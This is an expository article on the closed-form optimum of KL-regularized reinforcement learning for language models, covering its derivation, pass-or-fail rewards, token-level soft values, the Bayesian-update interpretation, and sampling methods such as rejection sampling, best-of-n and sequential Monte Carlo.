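# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, and whether training reaches it

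## Training a language model on reward with a penalty for drifting

KL-regularized reinforcement learning is a method for adjusting a language model that has already learned to predict text. Developers give the model prompts, score its responses, and change its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. They subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's output moves away from that of a fixed comparison model, usually the one that training started from. The penalty is based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

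The method spread through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preference data and train a second model to predict those preferences, then optimize the language model against the predictions. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT's release. It is now one part of a longer process, post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Lambert illustrates the effect of post-training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no post-training, gives the name, then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, trained with RLHF and other post-training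 methods, gives only the name and the dates of his two terms.

### Policies and rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

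For each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and here the policy π is this distribution. Most of the theory treats the whole response, rather than each token, as a single action. When the prompt is fixed, π(y) is short for π(y|x).

The set of possible responses is far too large to list, so any practical method has to work from samples. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. That makes more than 10¹¹² possible continuations for each prompt.

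A reward r(x, y) is a number that scores a response. It can come from a model of human preferences. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four continuations of a text and asked for the best. They then trained a network to give each continuation a score r, modeling the probability that a labeler would choose continuation b as exp(r(y_b)) divided by the sum of exp(r(yᵢ)) over all four. This score is only a proxy for quality. On four-way comparisons for two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When they trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

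The other common source of reward is an automatic check, such as a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for any other. Lambert calls training on such checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" and describes it as the newest type of post-training.

### What happens without a penalty

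The simplest objective is the expected reward, the average score of responses drawn from the policy:

E[r] = Σ π(y) r(y), summed over all responses y

The expected reward is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the highest reward of any response. It reaches that value only if every response with positive probability has the top score, because moving probability from a lower-scoring response to a top-scoring one raises the average. If a single response scores highest, the best policy gives that response every time.

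Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from two more familiar problems in reinforcement learning, poor exploration and faulty rewards. Even a perfect search over all responses, under a reward that captured human preferences exactly, would produce a model that always gives the same response. In practice, collapse makes text less fluent and less varied, and they cite reports of it in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. They concede that for a task like translation a user may want only the single best output, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

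A binary reward creates a different difficulty, because many responses tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that every distribution confined to passing responses has an expected reward of exactly 1. Expected reward alone therefore can't distinguish a policy that repeats one correct solution from one that spreads its probability over all the correct solutions its starting model could produce.

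### The penalty

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model π₀:

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The KL divergence of π from π₀ is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response is under π than under π₀. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats.

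KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and π₀ gives each a probability of one half. A earns a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so the expected reward equals the probability of A. The following table gives the divergence in both directions for four policies, and the objective J at two values of β.

| Probability of A under π | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π₀‖π) | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 1 |
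|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 0.087 | 0.659 | 0.618 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.716 | 0.532 |
| 1 | 0.693 | infinite | 0.653 | 0.307 |

The two directions of KL are nearly equal for small changes but can differ greatly for large ones. In the last row, π never gives B. The KL averaged over samples from π is only log 2, about 0.693 nats, because B never comes up. The KL averaged over samples from π₀ is infinite, because B comes up half the time and has zero probability under π. The penalty in J is KL(π‖π₀), which averages over the trained policy's own samples and is called the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over samples from the distribution that the policy is compared with.

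The table also shows the effect of the penalty strength β. Each nat of divergence must add at least β of reward to be worthwhile. Without the penalty, the best policy would always answer A. At β = 0.5, the best of the four policies answers A nine times in ten, and at β = 1, seven times in ten. At β = 1, always answering A scores worse than leaving the model unchanged, even though A is the only response with any reward.

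Ziegler and colleagues folded the penalty into the reward, so that each sampled response received the modified score

R(y) = r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The average of R over samples from π is J. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied. It also keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on, since a reward model can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task's definition, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. For summarization, they fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values mean little without the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

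Dymetman cites work from 2025 that advocates dropping the penalty altogether, arguing that it is needlessly conservative when models learn to write long chains of reasoning.

### One step of training

The objective ranks policies but doesn't specify how to change hundreds of millions of parameters to get a better one. Developers mostly use policy gradient methods, which repeat three steps. The current policy generates a batch of responses, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the training program shifts the parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

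The mathematical basis is one identity. Write θ for the parameters and ∇ for the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇E[r] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The right-hand side is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so we can estimate it from a batch without listing all 10¹¹² possible responses. To include the penalty, we replace r with R. The penalty also depends on θ, but the extra term this creates averages to zero.

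Implementations usually replace the raw score with an advantage, which is the score minus a baseline such as the average score for that prompt. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can make the gradient estimate less noisy. In the example with A and B, ignoring the penalty, a policy that chooses each response half the time has an average reward of 0.5. With that average as the baseline, A has an advantage of +0.5 and B has an advantage of −0.5. Because A and B are the only two responses, making B less likely makes A more likely, so sampling either one moves the policy toward A.

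*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which reuses each batch for several updates. PPO clips its objective to remove the incentive to push the ratio between an action's new and old probability outside a narrow band, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. In a language model, each token counts as an action. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which keeps the clipping but drops the separate network that PPO trains to estimate baselines. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The DeepSeekMath runs used 64 responses per question and a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.04.

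PPO's clipping is easy to confuse with the KL penalty in J. The clip compares the new policy with the policy that generated the current batch, which changes during training. The penalty compares the new policy with a fixed reference model, so it measures the total change since training began. Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, but theirs, like the clip, measured the change from the previous policy.

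### Where the objective came from

The objective comes from control theory, where the task is to steer a system, such as a robot arm, that random noise also pushes around. In *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005), Kappen studied problems in which the cost of steering grows with the square of the effort, and the same effort adds less to the cost where the noise is stronger. Under these conditions, a logarithmic change of variables turns the normally nonlinear equation for the optimal cost into a linear one. One can then find the best control by simulating the system without steering, weighting each simulated path by exp(−cost/λ), where λ is a constant that acts as a temperature, and averaging the initial directions of the noise using those weights.

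*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2007) made KL divergence an explicit cost. It studies Markov chains, systems that jump between states with given probabilities. A controller may rescale these probabilities freely, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. Todorov explains this cost as a payment to the chain, which has its own way of moving but "can be paid to behave" differently. The controller sets a price for each possible next state and pays the price of the state that occurs, and the expected payment is the KL divergence. With this cost, the best transition probabilities can be written down directly once the future cost of each state is known.

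Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on existing melodies, froze a copy of it as the reference, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory, with a KL penalty for departing from the frozen one. They did the same with text encodings of drug-like molecules. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data, because hand-written rewards are incomplete and often untrustworthy. Earlier work had often used pretraining only as a starting point that reinforcement learning could then overwrite. Their algorithms were variants of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step, rather than policy gradients.

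Ziegler and colleagues took the KL penalty from this work, replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and optimized with PPO. Korbak and colleagues describe this objective as the common recipe for RLHF.

### An exact answer and a finite path

For a bounded reward and any β above zero, J has exactly one maximizer among all possible policies. Its probabilities are the reference model's, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to add to one. Training involves a learning rate, a batch size and an order of prompts, none of which appear in this formula. The style runs of Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled continuations in batches of 1,024, with four passes over each batch, or roughly 7,800 small parameter updates.

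Ziegler and colleagues checked one case against the formula. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on an artificial reward from a sentiment classifier, and estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on 2 million continuations, the policies still fell well short of the best reward available at their level of divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. The check covered only moderate divergences because larger ones required too many samples. They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference model, although the formula allows only one value for each β.

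The objective has a single, exact optimum, but training takes a finite number of noisy steps through a network's parameters. How well does the optimum predict the trained model?

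## Deriving the optimum

Fix a prompt and multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β). The resulting weights favor well-rewarded responses, but they do not generally add to one. Their sum is the normalizer Z:

Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), summed over all responses y

Dividing each weight by Z gives a probability distribution, and this distribution is the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

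The proof compares an arbitrary policy π with π*. By definition, KL(π‖π*) is the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)) over responses drawn from π. Substituting the formula for π* splits the logarithm into log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β + log Z. Averaging each part gives

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π₀) − E[r]/β + log Z

The first two terms on the right equal −J(π)/β. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

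Z depends on the reward, the reference model and β, but not on π, so a policy can raise J only by reducing KL(π‖π*). By Gibbs' inequality, this divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* agree on every response. The proof uses the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. The average of log(π*/π) under π is then at most the average of π*/π − 1, which is at most zero, and KL(π‖π*) is minus the average of log(π*/π). The maximum of J is therefore β log Z, and only π* reaches it.

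*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives essentially this derivation. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves the identity in a general form that covers choosing a whole response and choosing a single token.

A different derivation uses a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximizing under a constraint. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, take this route, requiring the probabilities to add to one separately for each prompt. Differentiating J − λ(Σ π(y) − 1) with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives

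r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β − λ = 0

So π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β), and the constraint sets the constant of proportionality to 1/Z. This solution is a maximum because J is strictly concave in the probabilities. The Lagrangian method and the identity both give the optimum, but the identity also gives the exact amount by which J falls short of its maximum under any other policy.

Tan and Hong interpret π* as an energy-based model, a kind of distribution from statistical physics in which lower-energy states are more probable. Reward acts as negative energy and β as temperature.

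### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Response | π₀ | Reward | Weight at β = 1 | π* at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.5 | π* at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.28 | 0.600 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.38 | 2.217 | 0.27 |
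| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.34 | 5.460 | 0.66 |
| Sum | 1 | | Z = 2.154 | 1 | Z = 8.277 | 1 |

At β = 1, response 2 is the most likely, although response 3 earns one more unit of reward. That extra unit multiplies response 3's weight by e, about 2.7, but response 2 is three times as likely as response 3 under the reference model. At β = 0.5, the extra unit multiplies the weight by e², about 7.4, so response 3 becomes the most likely.

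The identity holds at β = 1, where the expected reward under π* is 1.0645 and its KL divergence from π₀ is 0.2970 nats. J is the difference, 0.7675, which equals log Z for Z = 2.1544. The next table compares π* with three other policies at the same β.

| Policy | E[r] | KL(π‖π₀) | J(π) | KL(π‖π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.268 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 1.300 | 0.585 | 0.715 | 0.053 |
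| (0, 0, 1) | 2.000 | 2.303 | −0.303 | 1.070 |
| π* | 1.064 | 0.297 | 0.768 | 0 |

In every row the last two columns add to 0.768, apart from rounding. Always giving the best response earns nearly twice the reward of π*, but the penalty more than cancels the gain.

### What follows from the formula

The KL penalty is zero for the reference model, so its J is its average reward. Training can therefore increase J by at most β KL(π₀‖π*), which is 0.268 in the example. Zhang shows that when β is large, this maximum gain is approximately the variance of the reward under π₀ divided by 2β. If the reference model's responses all have about the same reward, training can increase J only a little.

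Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) proposes estimating β log Z by sampling from that model, mainly for binary rewards. Rafailov and colleagues say that estimating Z takes a lot of computation. Z is harder to estimate when more of it comes from rare responses. In the example at β = 0.5, response 3 appears in one sample out of ten but accounts for 66% of Z.

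If π₀ gives a response zero probability, then so does π*, whatever the reward, because any policy that produced the response would incur an infinite penalty. As long as rewards are bounded, π* gives some probability to every response that π₀ can produce. Language models usually give every token a nonzero probability, but the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response can be more than e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely under π* as under π₀, so a response with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under π₀ stays below 10⁻²⁵.

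Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes Z:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = π₀(y)/π₀(y′) · exp( (r(y) − r(y′))/β )

π* depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor, so π* doesn't change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. This is convenient because human comparisons reveal only differences. In the usual models of preference data, adding the same number to the scores of all the options doesn't change the probability that a labeler chooses each one.

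Rafailov and colleagues built a training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), on this cancellation. They solve the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log( π*(y)/π₀(y) ) + β log Z

Direct Preference Optimization then substitutes the right-hand side into the preference model, where Z cancels because the model depends only on the difference between two rewards. The resulting loss fits the policy directly to pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

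Any policy π that gives positive probability to every response is optimal for some reward. If we define the reward as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), the same equation gives Z = 1 and π as the optimum. The formula therefore makes a testable prediction only when the reward is known independently.

π* is also the cheapest way to obtain its level of reward. If another policy had the same expected reward and a smaller KL divergence from π₀, it would have a higher J, which is impossible. Varying β therefore traces out the best possible tradeoff between reward and divergence. The policy (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) in the table earns 1.3 at a cost of 0.585 nats, while the optimum for β ≈ 0.72 earns the same for 0.578.

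Finally, the identity can be used to rank the policies in any restricted set, such as the distributions that a network can produce. Dymetman states that maximizing J within any such set is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence to π*. If only the first three policies in the table were available, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) would have both the highest J and the lowest divergence. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025), a paper on guiding text generation with scores for partial answers, treats the equivalence as a standard fact about regret, the gap between a policy's value and the best achievable value. That gap is exactly β KL(π‖π*).

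### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a binary reward, much of the formula reduces to arithmetic on one number, the reference model's pass rate p. Each passing response has a weight of exp(1/β) times its original probability, and each failing response keeps its original probability as its weight. Dymetman obtains

Z = 1 − p + p exp(1/β)

The pass rate of π*, written q, is the share of Z that comes from passing responses:

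q = p exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

In terms of odds, as Zhang writes it, the rule is shorter:

q/(1 − q) = exp(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

The KL cost follows from the two pass rates:

KL(π*‖π₀) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins. It depends only on their biases because π* preserves the relative probabilities among passing responses and among failing responses. In the earlier example with responses A and B, p is 0.5. The exact optimum gives A a probability of 0.88 at β = 0.5 and 0.73 at β = 1, close to the 0.9 and 0.7 given by the best policies in that example's table.

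Solving for β gives the penalty strength needed for a chosen pass rate:

β = 1 / ( log(q/(1 − q)) + log((1 − p)/p) )

Dymetman works this out for a target of 90% and base pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The table below adds a base rate of 1%, the KL divergences, and the pass rates that would result if β were the same for every base rate.

| Base pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL cost at 90% | KL cost as β → 0 | Pass rate at β = 0.228 |
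|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 90% |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 98.8% |
| 90% | infinite | 0 | 0.11 | 99.9% |

β alone is a poor guide to the policy it produces. Dymetman argues that using the same β with different base models conflates the target pass rate with the strength of the base model. He prefers to specify the target pass rate, estimate p from a batch of the base model's responses, and calculate β from the two. The same arithmetic applies to different prompts given to one model. At β = 0.228, the optimum passes on 45% of attempts at a problem that the base model solves 1% of the time, and on almost every attempt at a problem that the base model solves half the time.

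As β approaches zero, exp(1/β) grows without limit and q approaches 1. Failing responses lose all their probability, while each passing response approaches π₀(y)/p. The limit is the filtered model, the reference model conditioned on passing. Drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the failures would produce exactly this distribution. (With a graded reward, the same limit keeps only the responses with the top score.)

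Among all policies that always pass, the filtered model is the closest to π₀. For any such policy, Dymetman shows that

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖filtered model) + log(1/p)

A perfect pass rate therefore costs at least log(1/p), or 4.61 nats when the reference model passes once in a hundred attempts.

All policies that always pass have the same expected reward, but for any positive β, the filtered model has the highest J among them. Its margin over each of the others is proportional to β. One of Dymetman's examples has five responses, three of which pass. The reference model gives the passing responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, so the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. A policy that always gives the first response diverges from the reference model by 2.30 nats, compared with 0.69 for the filtered model. At β = 0.01, this difference changes J by only 0.016, the same amount as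 a 1.6-percentage-point change in the pass rate.

How close π* comes to the filtered model depends on the direction of the KL divergence. The forward divergence, averaged over the filtered model's samples, is log(1/q), which goes to zero as β does. The reverse divergence is infinite for every positive β, because π* gives failing responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none. An ordinary language model also gives every response some probability, so its reverse divergence is always infinite too. Dymetman points out that researchers therefore can't use the reverse divergence as a training objective, but they can use the forward one.

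### From whole responses to tokens

The formula reweights whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. Write s for the prompt together with the tokens produced so far, and sa for the same text with token a added. Under π*, the probability that a comes next is the total probability of all responses that begin with sa, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Both totals depend on the rewards of every possible continuation. A soft value function summarizes them:

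V(s) = β log E₀[ exp(r/β) | s ]

Here E₀ is the average over completions that the reference model would write after s. The next-token rule is then

π*(a|s) = π₀(a|s) exp( (V(sa) − V(s))/β )

For the bare prompt, V is β log Z, and for a finished response it is the reward. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a response cancels all the values in between and leaves π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also gives a recursion that computes the values backward from the end of the response. In the notation used here, it is

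V(s) = β log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β), summed over next tokens a

As β approaches zero, the sum comes to depend only on the best next token with nonzero probability under the reference model, and the recursion becomes ordinary dynamic programming.

To apply the rule to the three-response example, suppose the first token either commits the model to response 1 or leaves responses 2 and 3 open, and a second token decides between those two. The reference model gives the token that leaves them open a probability of 0.4, then gives response 2 a probability of 0.75 and response 3 a probability of 0.25. At β = 1, the soft value after that first token is log(0.75e + 0.25e²), or 1.36, compared with 0.77 at the start. The optimal policy gives the same token a probability of 0.4 × exp(1.36 − 0.77), or 0.72, which is the combined probability of responses 2 and 3 under π*.

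Training programs rarely have soft values and more often estimate a token's advantage, which here is the expected reward if the reference model continues after that token, minus the expected reward before it. Multiplying each token's probability by exp(advantage/β) and renormalizing generally produces a different policy from the optimal one. This is because the advantage is calculated as if the reference model will write the rest of the response, while the soft value accounts for the optimal policy also favoring well-rewarded tokens later on.

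The difference can change which token the policy prefers. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to begin with either of two tokens. The safe token always leads to a reward of 0.5. After the risky token, the reference model has a 0.1 probability of picking a second token that earns a reward of 1, and otherwise picks one that earns 0. The expected rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so reweighting by advantage selects the safe token 98% of the time. The soft values are 0.5 and 0.77, and the optimum selects the risky token 94% of the time, because it then picks the successful second token almost every time. J is 0.71 for the optimum and 0.44 for the policy built from advantages.

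Reweighting by advantage introduces a separate normalizer at each position, while the formula for whole responses has only one. Zhang states that the two policies therefore agree exactly when the product of the normalizers along a response is the same for every possible response to the prompt. Zhang still chooses the token-by-token version as the target of a training update, because final rewards are enough to compute its gradient. Training toward the whole-response optimum one token at a time would require a soft value for every partial response.

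### The assumptions

The derivation requires a positive β and rewards with an upper limit, which keeps Z finite. Its other assumptions concern how training works.

The reward must be a fixed function of the prompt and the response. In the pipeline Tan and Hong describe, developers train the reward model and freeze it before reinforcement learning begins. Some other methods score a response by how often it beats the policy's own responses. Zhang notes that in such self-play the opponent changes with each update, so the reward changes too.

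The formula also requires the reference model to stay fixed. Zhang's method instead penalizes divergence from whichever earlier version of the policy generated the data, so the formula describes the target of a single update, and that target changes as the reference model does. If each update reached its optimum exactly and the result became the next reference model, k updates would multiply the original probabilities by exp(kr/β), which has the same effect as dividing β by k.

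The derivation uses the exact averages in J, which are taken over all possible responses, but a training run has to estimate them from the responses it samples.

The maximization also ranges over the set of all probability distributions, which Rafailov and colleagues call a "general non-parametric policy class". Each response's probability can be adjusted separately, as long as the probabilities sum to one. A network computes the probabilities of all responses to all prompts from the same parameters, so there may be no parameter setting that yields π*.

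Allowing every distribution also assumes that the model writes the entire response. This assumption fails for agents that call tools with unpredictable results. In a counterexample by Zhang, the policy has only one available action, after which a fair coin decides whether the reward is 0 or 1, so every policy has an expected reward of one half. Applied to the whole sequence, the formula would make the winning outcome more likely, although the policy cannot influence the coin. At β = 1, it would give a value of 0.62. The correct optimum reweights only the model's own tokens and leaves the tool's output probabilities unchanged.

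Some theoretical work nevertheless substitutes π* for the trained model. Tan and Hong prove that when an instruction-tuned model repeatedly revises its own answers, the distribution of answers never moves further, in KL divergence, from a stable distribution that tends to favor better ones. The proof assumes that the reward measures the improvement from one answer to the next and that the pretraining data have a certain symmetry. It also sets the trained model equal to π*, so the result applies to a real model only to the extent that training reached the optimum. Zhang cautions that a theorem about recovering soft values from a trained policy likewise "describes an exact fit, not the outcome of neural optimization".

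## Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis h after seeing evidence e. Multiply the prior probability of h by the likelihood, which is the probability of seeing e if h is true, and rescale:

p(h|e) = p(h) p(e|h) / p(e)

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues interpret π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and π* as the posterior, with Z corresponding to p(e). Pretraining supplies a starting distribution over text, and the reward is the evidence used to update it.

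A posterior depends only on the prior and the evidence, not on the method used to calculate it. So if training computes a posterior, the random seed, learning rate and prompt order don't affect the final model.

### The optimality variable

A likelihood is a probability, but exp(r/β) exceeds 1 whenever the reward is positive. Korbak and colleagues therefore assume that rewards are never positive and introduce a binary variable O, the optimality variable, with

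p(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

Here the reward has already absorbed β. The variable O comes from control as inference, a framework that recasts choosing good actions as inferring which actions an agent took, given that they were good. Korbak and colleagues rely on a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine for this framework. They define O as a statement about whether the language model is optimal, but their equation attaches it to a single response. O is easiest to picture as a biased coin flipped for each response, with a higher chance of heads for better responses.

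In their example, r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. O = 1 means the text is inoffensive, and p(O = 1) is the probability that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

Any reward with a maximum fits this scheme, because subtracting the maximum from every reward leaves π* unchanged. In the earlier example with three responses, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 become −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the calculation is as follows.

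| Response | π₀ | Shifted reward | Probability that O = 1 | Product with π₀ | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.110 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.34 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 0.292 | 1 |

The last column is the same π* as before.

The training objective appears when the posterior is too expensive to compute. Variational inference is a standard remedy: choose a manageable family of distributions and search it for the member closest to the posterior. For any policy π that can produce every response,

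log p(O = 1) = log Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)) = log E[ exp(r(y)) π₀(y)/π(y) ]

where the average is over responses drawn from π. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log p(O = 1) ≥ E[r] − KL(π‖π₀)

The right-hand side is J at β = 1. Statisticians call it the evidence lower bound, and variational inference works by maximizing it. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*), as the identity in the previous section implies.

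In this derivation, the KL penalty follows from Bayes' theorem and Jensen's inequality, whereas the usual explanation is that developers add it to stop the model from drifting. Without the penalty, maximizing the objective would no longer approximate a posterior.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it separates modeling from inference, an idea they borrow from probabilistic programming. Modeling means writing down the distribution the developers want, and inference means finding a way to sample from it, at least approximately.

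Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define a target distribution. If a dialogue system must never curse but is otherwise unrestricted, the natural target is π₀(y) b(y)/Z, where b is 1 for text without curse words and 0 for text with them. This target gives zero probability to any text with curse words and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts.

The division separates two ways a model can go wrong. The target may fail to capture what people want, or training may fail to approximate the target. A better optimizer can fix only the second problem. Developers can also check a target before training by drawing approximate samples from it and reading them. In an online discussion of the paper, Korbak considered modeling the more neglected half, because researchers rarely write the target distribution down and analyze it. He expected progress on inference in any case, because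 inference in probabilistic models is a generic problem.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They point to Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes the forward KL divergence between a target distribution and the policy. This divergence is an average over samples from the target, so the method no longer maximizes an expected reward under the policy, yet its results are comparable to those of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Maximizing reward without a divergence penalty, by contrast, makes the model degenerate, so they conclude that the divergence accounts for the success of KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

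This is good evidence about which part of the objective matters, but weaker evidence about whether training reaches the posterior, since a method can produce fluent, varied, well-rewarded text and still be some way from it.

### Sampling from the posterior without training

Variational inference is one of two broad approaches. The other samples from the posterior directly, without changing the reference model's parameters. The only model that may need training is an auxiliary one that guides the sampling.

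The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws a response y from π₀ and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise it draws again. A response is kept when the coin O lands heads, so the kept responses follow π* exactly.

The average number of draws per accepted response is 1/p(O = 1). In the three-response example, that is 3.4 at β = 1 and 6.6 at β = 0.5. For a problem that the reference model solves 1% of the time, reaching a 90% pass rate takes an average of 90 draws per accepted response. In general, this average is at least exp(KL(π*‖π₀)), so a target 30 nats from the reference model would need more than ten trillion draws per accepted response.

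Best-of-n sampling stops after n draws and keeps the response with the highest reward. Under a binary reward, it returns a passing response with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and those responses follow the filtered model. With graded rewards, best-of-n generally samples from a different distribution than π*. The table compares best-of-4 with the optimum at β = 1.

| Response | Reward | π₀ | π* at β = 1 | Best of 4 |
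|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both give the best response a probability of 0.34, but best-of-4 gives the worst one less than half as much as π* does. They differ because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses. Let u(y) be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score below y. If there are no ties, best-of-n multiplies the probability of y by n·u(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The resulting distribution is the exact optimum for a different reward, log u(y), at β = 1/(n − 1). So best-of-n is also a Bayesian update in Korbak and colleagues' sense, but it uses the logarithm of a response's rank instead of its score. Its KL divergence from π₀ is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.77 nats for n = 15.

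Agents make sampling harder, because a single run can involve many actions and many replies from a website or a program. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, target the posterior for agents built on proprietary models. Outsiders can't change the parameters of such models or see their full token probabilities, but they can sample from them. The method uses sequential Monte Carlo, which works on many partial runs at once:

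1. Start N copies of the agent on the same task and let each take a step.
2. Give each partial run a weight that rises with the reward it can still expect, as estimated by a separately trained value network.
3. At certain steps, draw a new set of N runs from the old set in proportion to their weights. This tends to copy promising runs and drop poor ones.
4. Continue until the runs end.

With exact soft values, the weighted runs approach the posterior as N goes to infinity. Hwang and colleagues used N = 15 and trained the value network on the reward of one sampled continuation at a time. A network trained this way learns the ordinary expected reward instead of the soft value, which can reverse the preferred action, as the example of the safe and risky tokens showed. They report that this simpler training target still performed well compared with the one that requires more compute.

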